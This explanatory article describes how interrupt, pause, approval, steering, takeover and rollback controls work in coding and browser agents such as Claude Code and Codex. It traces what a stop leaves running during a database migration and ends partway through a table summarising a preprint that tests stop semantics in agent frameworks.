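# Interrupt, pause and takeover controls in coding and browser agents

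## The agent loop and the controls that act on it

Coding agents and browser agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating a computer. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, edits the files of a software project and runs commands in a terminal. A browser agent, such as OpenAI's Operator, clicks and types on web pages. Either may work for a long time on one instruction, and the user may want to stop the work, correct it or do part of it by hand before it finishes. The products offer controls for this, including a stop key, a pause button, a text box that stays open while the agent works, requests for permission, and a button that gives the user control of the browser.

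These controls can look similar on screen, but they act on different parts of the system. A person who picks the wrong one may find that the command they wanted to prevent has already run.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to upgrade a dependency (an outside library the project relies on), run the database migration the new version needs, and open a pull request. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database and often rewrites its data. A pull request is a request for colleagues to look at the changed code and merge it. The developer can restore the old version number in seconds, but a half-finished migration can leave a database that neither the old code nor the new code can use. Nobody can take back the notifications a pull request sends.

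The agent works through this job in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version in OpenAI's Codex. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a final message or with a tool call, which is a request that the software do something, such as run a command. The software carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again. For the upgrade, the sequence might run like this:

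1. The model asks to read the project's list of dependencies and the library's release notes. The software returns both texts.
2. The model asks for an edit to the version number and for an install command.
3. The model asks for a run of the test suite.
4. The model asks for the migration command.
5. The model asks for two commands, one to upload the new code and one to open the pull request.
6. The model writes a closing message and asks for nothing more, so the loop ends.

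That makes six requests to the model and five batches of tool calls, each of which can hold several calls. A tool call is text that gives a tool's name and arguments, and it has no effect outside the conversation until the software acts on it. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, an undated guide for developers who build on Claude Code, calls that only read can run at the same time, while edits and shell commands run one after another. The software would therefore read the two files at the start together, but would finish the edit before running the install command.

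A turn, as OpenAI also uses the word, is one user request and all the agent's work that follows, until the agent finishes or fails, or the user interrupts it. By this definition, the upgrade is one turn. Anthropic counts every round trip to the model as a turn, which would make the upgrade six turns. GitHub also counts round trips in *The agent loop*, an undated guide to the Copilot command-line agent, but its guide to sending messages to the same agent treats the whole response to one message as a turn.

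### Where new text can enter

Bolin explains that Codex sends the full conversation with each request, leaves no state on the server between requests, and builds each new prompt by adding items to the end of the old one. Once the model starts writing its reply, nobody can add to its input, so a new message from the user has to wait for the next request. During a turn, a correction can reach the model only at the model boundary, which is the point between one batch of tool results and the next request.

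The software has no such limit because it is an ordinary program. It can drop the connection while the model is mid-sentence or kill the process that is running a command. A user can therefore intervene in a running turn by killing a process, which is quick but may interrupt it halfway through an operation, or by sending a message, which lets the model adapt its plan but only after a delay that the user does not control.

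GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, an undated guide for developers who build on Copilot, obscures the delay in its overview by describing the agent as receiving a correction "in real time". According to the guide's own description of the internals, the software holds the message until just before the next request to the model, and if the model has already committed to a tool call, the correction takes effect after that call completes. If the migration takes twenty minutes and the developer types "use the test database" in the second minute, the model receives the message eighteen minutes later, when the migration has finished on the wrong database.

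### Four states of a tool call

What a person can still prevent depends on how far the tool call has got. The migration command passes through up to four states.

The model first writes the tool call, which arrives in fragments of JSON, a text format for structured data. According to Anthropic's documentation of streamed responses, the software can parse the whole call once the model closes that block of output. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes a faster mode in which the fragments may be incomplete or invalid if the reply breaks off. Stopping at this stage leaves the database unchanged. But the developer has little to judge by, because a half-written command may not yet name the database, and little time, because the model writes a short command in moments.

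A person has the most power over a call while it awaits approval, because the command is complete and readable but has not run. In the April 2026 Codex protocol, documented in OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the software announces the command, sends an approval request that can include the command and the folder it would run in, and waits. During the wait, the conversation has the status `waitingOnApproval`. The possible answers include accept, accept for the session, decline and cancel. Some of the labels are misleading to people reading the logs, because OpenAI names the announcement `item/started` and a proposed file edit has the status `inProgress` before the user has agreed to it.

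Many calls skip this state. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in this mode by default, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A developer who expects Claude Code to ask before running the migration may therefore never be asked.

Once the command is running, the software can try to kill it, and the result depends on the command. Killing a test suite halfway usually does no harm. If a database migration is killed, some databases undo all of its changes, and others keep the ones it had completed.

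Stopping the agent cannot undo a tool call that has already finished. It only keeps the model from building on the result, which can still be very useful. The developer who stops the agent right after the migration has a changed database but no pull request. Reversing the call's effects is a separate step. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but Anthropic notes that its snapshots don't cover actions on databases, outside services, or deployments.

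Calls from one batch can be in different states at once. When the agent uploads code and then opens a pull request, the upload may have finished while the command to open the pull request is still pending, meaning the model has issued it but it has not started. Stopping the agent then leaves the new code on the server with no pull request.

The record also limits how the software can handle a halted call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes how each tool call that Claude makes carries an identifier, which the software uses to match the call with its result. To fix a malformed reply, Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends returning one result for every call. Software that cancels a command therefore still has to supply a result in place of the command's output before it can send the conversation back to the model. When the user refuses a call, the software supplies a rejection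 message, and Anthropic reports that Claude then typically tries another approach or says that it could not proceed.

### The six controls

An interrupt is a user action that ends the current turn before the agent finishes it. The Esc key does this in Claude Code, and the `turn/interrupt` request does it in the Codex protocol. A pause halts the work but keeps the turn open so the work can resume. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) groups both under interruption, which lets the user "pause or stop" the agent. The difference matters when the user wants the work to continue. After a pause, the software resumes the loop where it stopped, with the same pending call. After an interrupt, the next message opens a new turn, and the model has to work out from the conversation what remains to do. It may well choose a different next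 step, even if the user just types "continue".

The Codex protocol of April 2026 has no general pause. OpenAI lists requests to start, steer and interrupt a turn, and a turn ends as completed, interrupted or failed. The closest thing to a pause is an approval prompt, which holds a tool call until the user allows or refuses it. This stops the loop with the turn still open. The user cannot trigger a prompt at will, because it appears only when the software's rules or a request from the model call for it. Feng and colleagues value interruption partly because it lets users reassert their authority without relying on the agent to decide when to involve them.

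Messages sent during a turn are either queued or steering messages. The software holds a queued message until its delivery condition is met, often when the turn ends. A steering message joins the turn in progress, and the model reads it at the next model boundary. GitHub's version queues messages by default and delivers them in the order they arrived, and each queued message starts its own full turn. If a turn ends before the model has read a steering message, the message moves to the front of the queue.

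A developer can queue a message such as "Also update the changelog", but "Use the test database" needs to be sent as a steering message, and even then it helps only if the model has not yet issued the migration command. GitHub recommends steering when an agent is about to make a mistake, on the ground that the message arrives before the mistake does. That is true if the mistake lies beyond the next model boundary, but if the mistaken call is already waiting to run, the developer needs to refuse it or interrupt. The on-screen labels are a poor guide here too. Claude Code shows a message typed during a tool call as "queued", but according to Anthropic's documentation, current to version 2.1.314, the model reads it within the same turn, as soon as the running calls finish, which makes it steering by the definitions above.

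In a takeover, the person operates the browser in place of the agent. Feng and colleagues give Operator's takeover mode as their example, and extend the idea to systems in which the user takes over single steps of the agent's plan. An interrupt also stops the agent from clicking, but it ends the turn and does not by itself give the person control of the browser. During a takeover, the person signs in or fills in a form, and can then hand the browser back for the same task. The page may have changed a lot by then, and the model has no record of the changes unless the software supplies one.

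Coding agents on a developer's own machine have less need for a takeover mode, since the developer can open the same files in an editor at any time. The agent may still be working on those files, so the developer is sharing them with the agent rather than taking over. Claude Code handles one consequence of this sharing by adding a note to the context when a file the model read earlier changes on disk, according to Anthropic.

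### Abort, finish the step or roll back

Defining "interrupt" settles what happens to the turn but not what should happen to the command in progress. Feng and colleagues raise this question in their study of 22 publicly available agent systems, drawn from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. They grouped what they found into six interface patterns that a regulator could require, one of which is control transfer, meaning interruption and takeover. They argue that how well control transfer works depends on how the system handles actions that are under way or just completed: whether it aborts at once, finishes the current step, or offers a safe way to roll back.

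They do not choose among these options, and their method could not have settled the question, because they analysed interface elements and did not measure what the stop button did. The upgrade example suggests that no single behaviour suits every command. Aborting at once suits the test suite, and the edited version number is easy to roll back. The migration is harder. Aborting may leave the database half changed, finishing the step completes the change the developer wanted to prevent, and a reverse script, if one exists, may not restore data that the forward script deleted.

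This also affects the paper's policy proposal. Feng and colleagues want outside evaluators to check that a required control exists and "behaves as expected". Checking that the control exists is easy, but to check its behavior, someone has to decide what a halted migration ought to do, and the answer can differ between databases.

The table sets out the six controls in their general form. Products depart from it in places.

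| Control | Does the loop stop? | What happens to the tool call? | What does the model learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | Yes, and the turn ends | A pending call does not start; the software tries to cancel a running one; a finished one stands | Nothing until the next request, which carries whatever record the software made |
| Pause | Yes, but the turn stays open | A pending call waits; a running one may finish first | Nothing, unless the software adds a note when work resumes |
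| Queued message | No | It goes ahead as normal | The message, once the delivery rule allows, often in the next turn |
| Steering message | No | A running call finishes first | The message, at the next model boundary |
| Approval prompt | It waits, with the turn open | It starts only if the user allows it | The call's result, or a rejection message |
| Takeover | The agent stops operating the browser; the turn usually stays open | New browser actions wait until the person hands back control | The state of the page afterwards, and only as much of what the person did as the software passes on |

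## Stopping a coding agent in the middle of a turn

Claude Code and Codex each have a key that ends the current turn. What the key prevents depends on when the developer presses it. In the upgrade example, the developer could press it while the model is still writing the migration command, while the command awaits approval, or ten minutes into the migration. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly describe what happens to the turn, but they are much less clear about what happens to a command that is already running.

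### Esc and Ctrl+C in Claude Code

Pressing Esc in Claude Code will "interrupt the turn without submitting your draft", according to Anthropic's documentation, current to version 2.1.314. The draft is the text the developer has typed but not sent, so a developer who is halfway through typing a correction when the migration command appears can stop the agent first and finish typing afterwards. If other messages are already waiting, Claude Code sends them as soon as the turn ends, so the agent may start work again immediately.

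Anthropic's older instructions, from July 2025, listed a different key, Ctrl+C, as the "standard interrupt", with the description "Cancel current input or generation". They listed a single press of Esc only under Vim editing mode, where it switches from typing text to giving editing commands. Esc may still have had an effect on a running turn at the time.

In the July 2025 description, Ctrl+C can cancel either the text in the input box or the reply in progress. The current documentation describes it as the key that clears a draft. From version 2.1.288, pressing Up right after clearing a draft restores it, and from version 2.1.292, Claude Code keeps the ten most recent cleared drafts for the session. Someone who learned the keys in 2025 may press Ctrl+C during a turn, lose a half-typed message and find the agent still working, so Esc is the safer key for stopping a turn.

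Pressing Esc twice triggers a separate function rather than a stronger stop. In July 2025 it opened the previous message for editing. In a later 2025 edition of the same page, Anthropic had changed it to restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. A developer who presses the key repeatedly in alarm may end up in a rewind menu.

Esc has other uses, depending on what is on the screen. In Claude Code's diff dialog, which shows the agent's edits, one press returns from a file to the list of files and another closes the dialog. In the inline search through old prompts, Esc accepts the current match. So it is worth checking that the turn has ended before leaving the keyboard.

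If the developer presses Esc while the model is writing a call, the call never runs, for the reasons given in the previous section. If the developer presses it during the migration, the result is less clear. Anthropic documents that Esc stops the turn, but not whether it also stops a running command. It does document that Ctrl+B moves a running command to the background, where it keeps running. After pressing Esc, the developer should check the database or the list of running processes before assuming that the migration has stopped.

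### The interrupt request in Codex

In the Codex terminal, Esc and Ctrl+C can both trigger the same internal operation, `Op::Interrupt`. The operation has the label "Ctrl+C / Esc interrupt" in a change note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a fork (separately maintained copy) of the open-source Codex code.

Codex also has a `/stop` command, which stops the background terminals that the session has started, according to OpenAI's undated guide *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. It does not end the turn, so a developer who types it to halt the agent may kill a development server and leave the agent working.

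Other programs stop Codex through the app server, which runs the agent and exchanges messages with a client, meaning the interface that the user sees. Lin (2025), in *app server*, added the `turn/interrupt` request on 6 November 2025 as a light wrapper around logic that Codex already had. A shortened exchange for the upgrade would look like this:

```json
{ "method": "turn/interrupt", "id": 8, "params": { "threadId": "thr_upgrade", "turnId": "turn_1" } }
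{ "id": 8, "result": {} }
{ "method": "turn/completed", "params": { "turn": { "id": "turn_1", "status": "interrupted" } } }
```

The client sends the first line, and the server sends the other two. A thread is a whole conversation and can hold many turns, so the request includes identifiers for both the thread and the turn. The turn identifier matters if the developer presses the key just as one turn ends and the next begins, because the stop should not interrupt the new turn. OpenAI documents a similar check for steering messages, which fail if their turn identifier does not match the active turn.

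The server's empty reply to request 8 acknowledges the request but doesn't show whether the turn or the migration has ended. According to OpenAI's *app server*, the undated developer notes that accompany the code, the server requests cancellation of the turn, and a client should wait for the `turn/completed` event to confirm that the interruption has finished.

The architecture explains why those can be different moments. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) describes a message processor that translates each client request into an operation for the session running the thread, and turns that session's events into notifications for the client. A stop has to pass through these parts and reach a command that runs in its own process. Meanwhile, the migration may change another thousand rows, or finish. A client that shows "Stopped" when it receives the empty reply may show it too early.

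OpenAI's notes contain a clearer example of the same gap, in which a client runs a command outside any turn. The client starts the command with request 33 and later sends request 37 to terminate it. The server first answers request 37 with an empty result. It then answers request 33 with exit code 137, which by Unix convention means that a kill signal ended the process. OpenAI specifies that the server does not answer request 33 until the process has exited, so this answer confirms that the command has stopped.

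The `interrupted` status describes the turn. The command's own status is in its final event, `item/completed`, which OpenAI calls authoritative. That status can be `completed`, `failed` or `declined`, with no separate value for a command that someone stopped halfway. To find out how far the migration got, the developer needs to check the exit code, the output and probably the database itself.

What the stop achieves again depends on its timing:

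- **While the model is writing**, the unfinished call does not run. Codex has an optional feature that makes this stage more useful for file edits. With `apply_patch_streaming_events` enabled, the client receives proposed changes as the model writes them and before the software applies them, so the developer can watch a bad edit take shape and stop it. The feature covers edits to files, not shell commands such as the migration.
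- **While a command awaits approval**, the interrupt clears the request. The server then sends `serverRequest/resolved`, which is also the notification it sends after the user answers. A client should remove the prompt when this arrives, but should not record it as consent.
- **While a command is running**, the server requests cancellation of the turn that contains it. Background terminals survive.

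Closing the window does not reliably stop Codex. In the web version, the agent runs in a container on a server, and Chen explains that OpenAI keeps the state there so that work continues if the browser tab closes. Similarly, when a client unsubscribes from a thread on the app server, the client stops receiving events, but the server keeps the thread loaded until it has had no subscribers and no activity for 30 minutes.

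### Refusing a command before it runs

At an approval prompt, the developer can stop the migration before it touches the database, without having to race against it.

Codex has two ways to refuse, `decline` and `cancel`. OpenAI lists both in the April 2026 protocol without defining the difference, but the code partly explains it. The code that translates between the protocol and the agent's internal decisions, preserved in *Agent IDE*, maps `decline` to `Denied` and `cancel` to `Abort`. According to comments in Docs.rs' *codex-cli-sdk 0.0.1*, the documentation of a library for controlling Codex, after `Denied` the agent should try an alternative approach, and after `Abort` it should stop until the user's next command.

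That library appears to come from an outside developer, so its comments are weaker evidence than a definition from OpenAI would be, but they fit the names in the Codex code. According to the comments, declining and cancelling both refuse the command, but the agent carries on after a decline and stops working after a cancel.

If the developer declines the migration, the model may look for another way to make the same change, such as by writing the database statements itself and asking to run them directly. The approval rules determine whether that new tool call triggers another prompt. Declining makes sense when the developer dislikes this particular command but still wants the upgrade. Canceling is the better choice if the developer no longer wants the database touched at all.

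The buttons may not show this choice. Chen's article includes a prompt from the VS Code extension with three options: allow the command, allow it and stop asking about commands that start the same way, or refuse. The user cannot tell from the single "No" whether the agent will carry on. OpenAI's protocol lets the server send a list of available decisions, so a client can show the exact choices that apply.

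The main answers to a command prompt in Codex work as follows:

| Answer | Does this command run? | What happens afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| `accept` | Yes | The turn continues, and later commands may bring new prompts |
| `acceptForSession` | Yes | Identical requests in this session no longer need an answer |
| `acceptWithExecpolicyAmendment` | Yes | Codex changes its command rules, so similar commands may run without a prompt |
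| `decline` | No | The agent continues and may try another approach |
| `cancel` | No | The agent stops until the user's next message |

The second and third answers save time, but they give the developer fewer chances to refuse later. If the developer allows every command that begins with the name of the migration tool, the next migration may run without a prompt, and the developer can then stop it only by interrupting it after it has started.

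According to OpenAI, Codex groups simultaneous requests for network access by host, protocol and port. One approval may therefore let through several connections waiting for the same destination.

In Codex, the `approvalsReviewer` setting determines who answers approval requests. The default is the user. If the developer changes it to `auto_review`, a subagent assesses the risk of each request and approves or denies it. The developer can overrule a denial with the `/approve` command, which makes Codex retry the action once. But if the subagent approves a request, the command may already be running by the time the developer disagrees.

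In Claude Code, refusing a command does not necessarily stop the agent, since the model may respond to the rejection message by trying something else. Anthropic describes this behaviour for developers who build their own programs on Claude Code. It is unclear from this description whether a bare "no" at the terminal's own prompt ends the turn as well as blocking the command, or whether adding a reason changes that. To stop everything, a developer can refuse the command, then press Esc if the agent is still working.

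Adding a reason to a refusal can be very effective. A steering message such as "use the test database" comes too late once the migration is running. If the developer instead refuses the migration and adds the same words, the model receives them before any migration has run. A bare refusal doesn't show whether the developer objected to the database, the timing or the whole idea of a migration.

### GitHub Copilot CLI and Cursor

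According to GitHub's undated guide to steering Copilot CLI, a user who rejects a tool's request for permission can add feedback in the same step.

The guide gives no key for ending a turn. GitHub suggests typing a new prompt to "interrupt an agent that is heading in the wrong direction", but says Copilot processes such a message as part of the active task, so the turn continues with the new instruction. That can redirect an agent that is about to write the wrong code, but it is a poor way to halt a running migration.

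Where the documentation leaves such gaps, a developer can run a harmless test. They can ask the agent to run a command that adds the time to a scratch file once a second for two minutes, press the stop control after ten seconds, and watch the file from another window. If new lines keep appearing, the control has left the command running and has at most ended the turn. To test the approval stage, they can ask for a command that needs permission, refuse the request without giving a reason, and see whether the agent proposes something else.

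The same test works in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and in any other product that runs commands. The test is worth repeating after a major update, because Codex has changed what an interrupt does to background terminals. A clean stop while writing to a scratch file doesn't show what state an interrupted database migration would be left in, and a command that starts other processes may leave some of them running.

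### Continuing is not resuming

Typing "continue" after an interrupt does not resume the old turn, although it may appear to. Many users will type it expecting the agent to pick up where it left off.

OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, an undated collection of its Codex documentation, says that the agent's loop ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it. The user can later "resume" the thread by sending another prompt, which continues the conversation. The `/resume` command in the terminal reloads the transcript of a saved conversation, and the `thread/resume` request reopens a thread so that new turns can be added. Neither restores a turn that was in progress.

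To resume the interrupted upgrade, the developer types "continue", and the client sends a `turn/start` request for the same thread. The server creates a new turn with a new identifier, while the old one keeps its `interrupted` status. The model receives the earlier conversation, whatever Codex recorded about the interruption, and the word "continue".

When a user forks a thread in Codex, the conversation is copied into a new thread. If the agent is working at the time, OpenAI specifies that the copy looks as if the user had interrupted the turn first, so it contains no suspended turn that could resume.

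How much this matters depends on when the developer stopped the agent. If the model was still writing the migration command, it will probably write it again, and little is lost. If the developer interrupted at the approval prompt, the model may propose the same migration, and the developer has to refuse it again. Interrupting during the migration is dangerous because the model may respond to "continue" by rerunning the script from the beginning, on a database that the first run has already partly changed.

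A better message in that case would ask the agent to find out which changes took effect and report back before changing anything else. Starting a new turn lets the developer restart the work under stricter rules, because a `turn/start` request, unlike a steering message, can carry new settings, including the approval policy and the limits on what commands may access. Those settings become the default for later turns in the thread.

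### Is there a real pause?

Some features of Claude Code and Codex resemble a pause. Since version 2.1.234, Claude Code can wait when a subscriber reaches a usage limit in the middle of a task. The session stays open, shows when the limit will reset and continues automatically after the reset. If the computer was asleep for more than about 30 minutes and the limit reset in that time, Claude Code waits for the user to press Enter before continuing.

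After the wait, Claude Code automatically prompts the model to pick up the task where it stopped, according to Anthropic. This works like typing "continue", although on the screen it looks like a paused turn. If the user has a script that screens new prompts, it can block this one and keep the task from continuing. Users can't start such a wait at will, because it happens only when they reach the limit. After three automatic continuations in a row, Claude Code no longer continues by itself.

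In Codex, a user can give the agent a lasting objective with `/goal`, such as finishing the migration while keeping the tests passing, and can then type `/goal pause` and `/goal resume`. In its guide to these commands, OpenAI describes pausing the goal but does not state that `/goal pause` halts a turn in progress or holds a tool call. Someone who needs to stop a migration should therefore use the interrupt.

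The approval prompt is at least as close to a pause as the usage-limit wait or the goal command, and GitHub's steering guide for Copilot CLI does not describe a pause. On this evidence, these coding agents let the user stop them and start them again.

A limited pause looks technically simple. Codex can already hold a turn open at an approval prompt, and Bolin's account of its agent loop suggests that it could also wait before the next model call for as long as the user liked. The user could read the agent's changes during the pause and then let the same turn continue.

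Such a pause would not help once the migration was running, since it would take effect only after the command had finished. To pause the command itself, the software would have to suspend its process, which operating systems can do, but the database would keep running. It might keep tables locked while it waited for the next instruction, blocking the live application that uses them, or it might drop the connection and undo the work. Pausing such a command partway through could do more damage than letting it finish.

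## What a stop leaves running and what it does not undo

A developer who presses the stop key fifteen minutes into a twenty-minute migration probably wants the agent to take no further steps, the migration script to stop running, and the database to go back to the way it was. An interrupt ends the agent's loop, so the agent won't go on to open a pull request. It may or may not end the script, which runs as a separate process. Neither Claude Code nor Codex restores the database.

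### Commands that leave the turn

Anthropic's current instructions for Claude Code leave open whether Esc kills a running command. An older edition of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, from around version 2.1.132, describes Esc as a way to "stop the current response or tool call mid-turn", with the work done so far left in place. This answers the question for a command in the foreground, where the turn is waiting for the result, but not for a slow migration, which soon moves to the background.

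According to Anthropic's reference for the built-in tools, each foreground command in Claude Code has a timeout of two minutes, which the model can extend to as much as ten with the standard settings. When a command reaches its timeout, Claude Code usually moves it to the background, where it keeps running while the agent does other things. The migration therefore moves to the background after two minutes, or ten at the latest. If a developer presses Esc in the fifteenth minute, that ends the agent's current turn, but the agent had already stopped waiting for the migration.

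Commands that begin with `sleep` are an exception and end at their timeout. If the user has turned off background work, all commands end at their timeout.

The timeout moves the command to the background, where it keeps running, although most people would expect the command to end. For a migration, moving it is arguably safer, since killing the script at two minutes could leave the database half changed. The tool result reports the move to the model, with a task ID and the path of the file that collects the output, but a developer looking at another window may not have noticed it.

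The model can also start a command in the background with the `run_in_background` option. The user can move one there by pressing Ctrl+B, or sometimes by sending a queued message early with Ctrl+Enter. Once the migration is in the background, the loop can continue, so the model may upload the new code and open the pull request while the migration is still changing the database.

A background command that the main conversation started keeps running after Claude's final response, until it exits, someone stops it, or it reaches a time limit. Anthropic doesn't list an interrupt as one of the things that end it, so the developer should assume that the migration keeps running after they press Esc.

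The time limit on background commands is unlikely to help. Anthropic introduced it for every session in version 2.1.285, but since version 2.1.288 it has applied only to sessions that run unattended, such as automated jobs and cloud sessions. In those sessions, a background command gets 30 minutes by default, and the model can request up to two hours when it starts one. In a terminal on the developer's own machine, a migration stuck waiting for a database lock can stay in the background for as long as the session lasts. A quiet migration is also unlikely to trigger the two other automatic cutoffs Anthropic describes, which apply when output exceeds 5 GB or when memory is critically short and the session has been idle for at least 30 minutes.

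The developer can stop the migration from `/tasks`, where Anthropic says users can check on or stop anything in the background of the current session. Stopping a task there doesn't stop Claude, which moves on instead of waiting for the command and might attempt the migration again. It is safer to press Esc first and then stop the task.

Exiting Claude Code ends its background tasks. On macOS and Linux, this includes processes that have detached from the shell that started them. But if the developer moves the whole session to the background, its tasks keep running. If a task was running a script against a database, the database server may keep executing the last statement it received for a while after the script has been stopped, so the developer still needs to check the database.

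### Subagents and background sessions

The main agent may hand the migration to a subagent, which works in its own context and returns only a result. Anthropic runs subagents in the background by default, which affects what happens to the commands they start.

If a subagent runs in the foreground, its commands stop when its run ends, whether it finished, failed or was interrupted by the user. Interrupting it therefore kills a migration it started, even if the migration had already moved to the background. If the subagent itself runs in the background, a command it started can keep running after the subagent's final response. The developer may not have chosen, or even noticed, which mode the subagent is running in.

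A background subagent's permission prompts appear in the main session, labeled with the subagent's name. Pressing Esc at one of these prompts denies that one tool call but leaves the subagent running. The subagent may then try another way to change the database, as the main agent may after a refusal.

The older edition of *Interactive mode* lists a separate shortcut for stopping subagents, Ctrl+X Ctrl+K. Pressing it twice within three seconds kills every background subagent in the session. A user can stop just one with `/tasks`.

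More work has been moving out of the turn over time. In its release notes, Anthropic (2026) lists three such changes from the first week of November:

- A message to a running background agent now arrives sooner, because Claude Code moves the agent's current command to the background without stopping it.
- Background subagents on all providers now move a shell command to the background after three minutes. This keeps the prompt cache, a stored copy of earlier processing that makes the next request cheaper, from expiring.
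- When an outside tool server runs a call as a long task, Claude Code moves the call to the background immediately.

These changes let the agent respond sooner or at lower cost, but they also move some of the running work outside the turn that Esc ends.

Whole sessions can also run in the background. In agent view, a screen that lists these sessions, Esc returns the user to the shell, but according to Anthropic the sessions keep running. In version 2.1.200, Anthropic fixed a bug in which a background session that stalled and restarted would rerun a turn the user had cancelled with Esc. That bug could have caused the migration to run a second time.

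### Background terminals in Codex

In Codex, `turn/interrupt` ends a single turn but leaves background terminals running, according to OpenAI's developer notes on the app server. A separate request, `thread/backgroundTerminals/clean`, ends the background terminals for the whole thread.

OpenAI doesn't explain the separation in its protocol documentation, but a plausible reason is that when the agent starts a development server in one turn, the developer will often want it in the next turn too. Stopping the agent to correct a small mistake shouldn't take the server down.

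If the migration script is running in a background terminal, Codex can report the turn as `interrupted` while the script continues to change the database. The separate cleaning request stops the script, but it also stops the development server, because it has no field for choosing a terminal and so stops every background terminal in the thread.

In the April 2026 protocol, the cleaning request, which stops the terminals, is also experimental, and the server rejects it unless the client asked for experimental features when it connected. An editor that uses only stable features can therefore offer a stop button for the turn but can't send the cleaning request. In Codex's own terminal interface, the user can stop the terminals with the `/stop` command.

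| Action | What it ends | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Esc during a Claude Code turn | The turn and a foreground command | Background commands and background subagents |
| Esc at a background subagent's permission prompt | One tool call | The subagent |
| Ctrl+X Ctrl+K twice in Claude Code | Every background subagent in the session | The main turn and its background commands |
| Stopping an item in `/tasks` | That command or subagent | The main turn |
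| Exiting Claude Code | The session's background tasks | Separate background sessions |
| `turn/interrupt` in Codex | The turn | Background terminals |
| `/stop` in Codex | Background terminals | The turn |

### Automatic continuation after a usage limit

A halted agent can also start again without anyone pressing a key. When Claude Code reaches a usage limit, it can wait for the limit to reset and then prompt the model to continue the task. This is on by default in interactive sessions where the user has signed in with a claude.ai subscription. Suppose the agent reaches the limit during the upgrade, just after the tests pass, and the limit resets three hours later while the developer is at dinner. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, and the next step is the migration.

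The permission settings then determine whether the migration runs. Claude Code still applies them in the continued task, so it may stop at a permission prompt and wait for the developer to come back. In auto mode, the classifier may allow the command.

While the countdown is on the screen, the developer can cancel the wait by pressing Esc at an empty prompt or by pressing Ctrl+C. The `/rate-limit-options` menu has the same choice. After the wait is cancelled, nothing continues until the developer sends a prompt or chooses to wait again. The cancellation applies only to the current reset window, so if the developer resumes work and later reaches another limit, Claude Code can start a new wait by itself.

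The count toward the cap of three automatic continuations starts over when the user sends a prompt, so the cap limits how long the agent can carry on unattended but not how many times it can restart over a long session. Exiting Claude Code ends the wait for the limit to reset, and resuming the session later doesn't bring it back. Claude Code also doesn't start a wait by itself when the reset is more than 24 hours away, which is often the case with weekly limits.

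A user can turn the feature off by setting `autoContinueAtUsageLimit` to false. The quick form of the `/config` command can change this setting to false but not back to true because, Anthropic says, the setting "grants unattended execution". The feature is still on by default, which is a little surprising given that reason. In August, Anthropic (2026) added a similar feature to the desktop app as a checkbox that the user has to tick each time a session-limit notice appears. The desktop version retries the interrupted turn instead of sending the model a new prompt.

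### Rewind and rollback

Undoing the agent's work takes a separate command. In Claude Code, `/rewind` lists the user's earlier prompts, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both to their state before a chosen prompt. Anthropic says Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints. By default, it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one.

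The snapshots cover changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools but not changes that shell commands make, and the dependency upgrade involves both. Claude edits the version number with an editing tool, so a rewind restores the old number. The install command then changes the lock file, which records the exact version of every installed library, and downloads the new library. A rewind undoes neither change. Afterward, the project specifies the old version but has the new one installed, so the developer has to run the install command again to get meaningful test results.

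A rewind in Claude Code also does not undo most edits made by subagents. The main exception is edits made by a forked skill (a packaged set of instructions that runs in a subagent) when it runs in the foreground. Anthropic recommends using git, a version-control system, to revert the others. A rewind also skips files that are symbolic or hard links, and Claude Code shows a warning with the number skipped.

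Restoring only the files or only the conversation can leave the model with incorrect information about the project. Developers who build on Claude Code can use a function that restores files, but Anthropic notes that it leaves the conversation intact, so the model still has a record of edits that no longer exist. Restoring only the conversation keeps the edits but removes the model's record of making them.

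Codex's `thread/rollback` removes a chosen number of recent turns from the context in memory and adds a rollback marker to the saved log. OpenAI doesn't describe any effect on files, so the edited version number will probably stay as it is.

Rolling back the conversation turn that ran the migration can be worse than leaving it in the history. The database keeps its new structure, but the model no longer has any record of the change. If the developer then repeats the original request, the model will probably propose the same migration again. It would be sensible to undo the database changes by hand before rolling back, or at least to mention them in the next message.

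Rewind and rollback work on data that the agent's own software holds, so they cannot undo a sent email or a push to a remote repository. A push copies the commits to another server. Colleagues may download them within seconds, and the server may automatically start tests or a deployment. The developer can push a correcting commit and close the pull request, but those are new actions and may notify everyone again. An email is even harder to undo because the recipient's mail server already has the message.

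### What *Stop Means Stop* found

The products described so far have no shared definition of a successful stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, proposes one with four conditions, written for software that lets an operator approve, cancel or time-limit an agent's actions:

1. While a run is waiting for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
2. An action that the operator rejects never takes effect.
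3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the caller (the person or program that ordered the stop) has seen the cancellation or timeout, no further action from the run takes effect.

An action "takes effect" at the point where the tool can no longer undo it on its own, such as when it hands off an email for delivery. Khan leaves rollback out of the definition. A stop could therefore meet all four conditions and still leave the database half changed, provided nothing more changed after the developer saw that the run had stopped. The migration fits this definition awkwardly because it may have hundreds of such points, one for each statement the database makes permanent.

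Khan tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. He didn't test Claude Code, Codex or any browser agent. One of the six, OpenAI's Agents SDK, is a different product from Codex, so its results don't carry over to Codex. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who also distributes a tool meant to fix the problems he reports. He has made the test code available for review.

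Most of the tests use no language model. Khan wrote a very small workflow for each control, with a simulated action that adds a line to a log. The log shows whether the action happened before or after the stop. He decided in advance what would count as a failure.

| Framework | Runs a neighbouring action during an approval pause? | Action lands after cancellation? | Action lands after a timeout? | Repeats an earlier action on resuming? |
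|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
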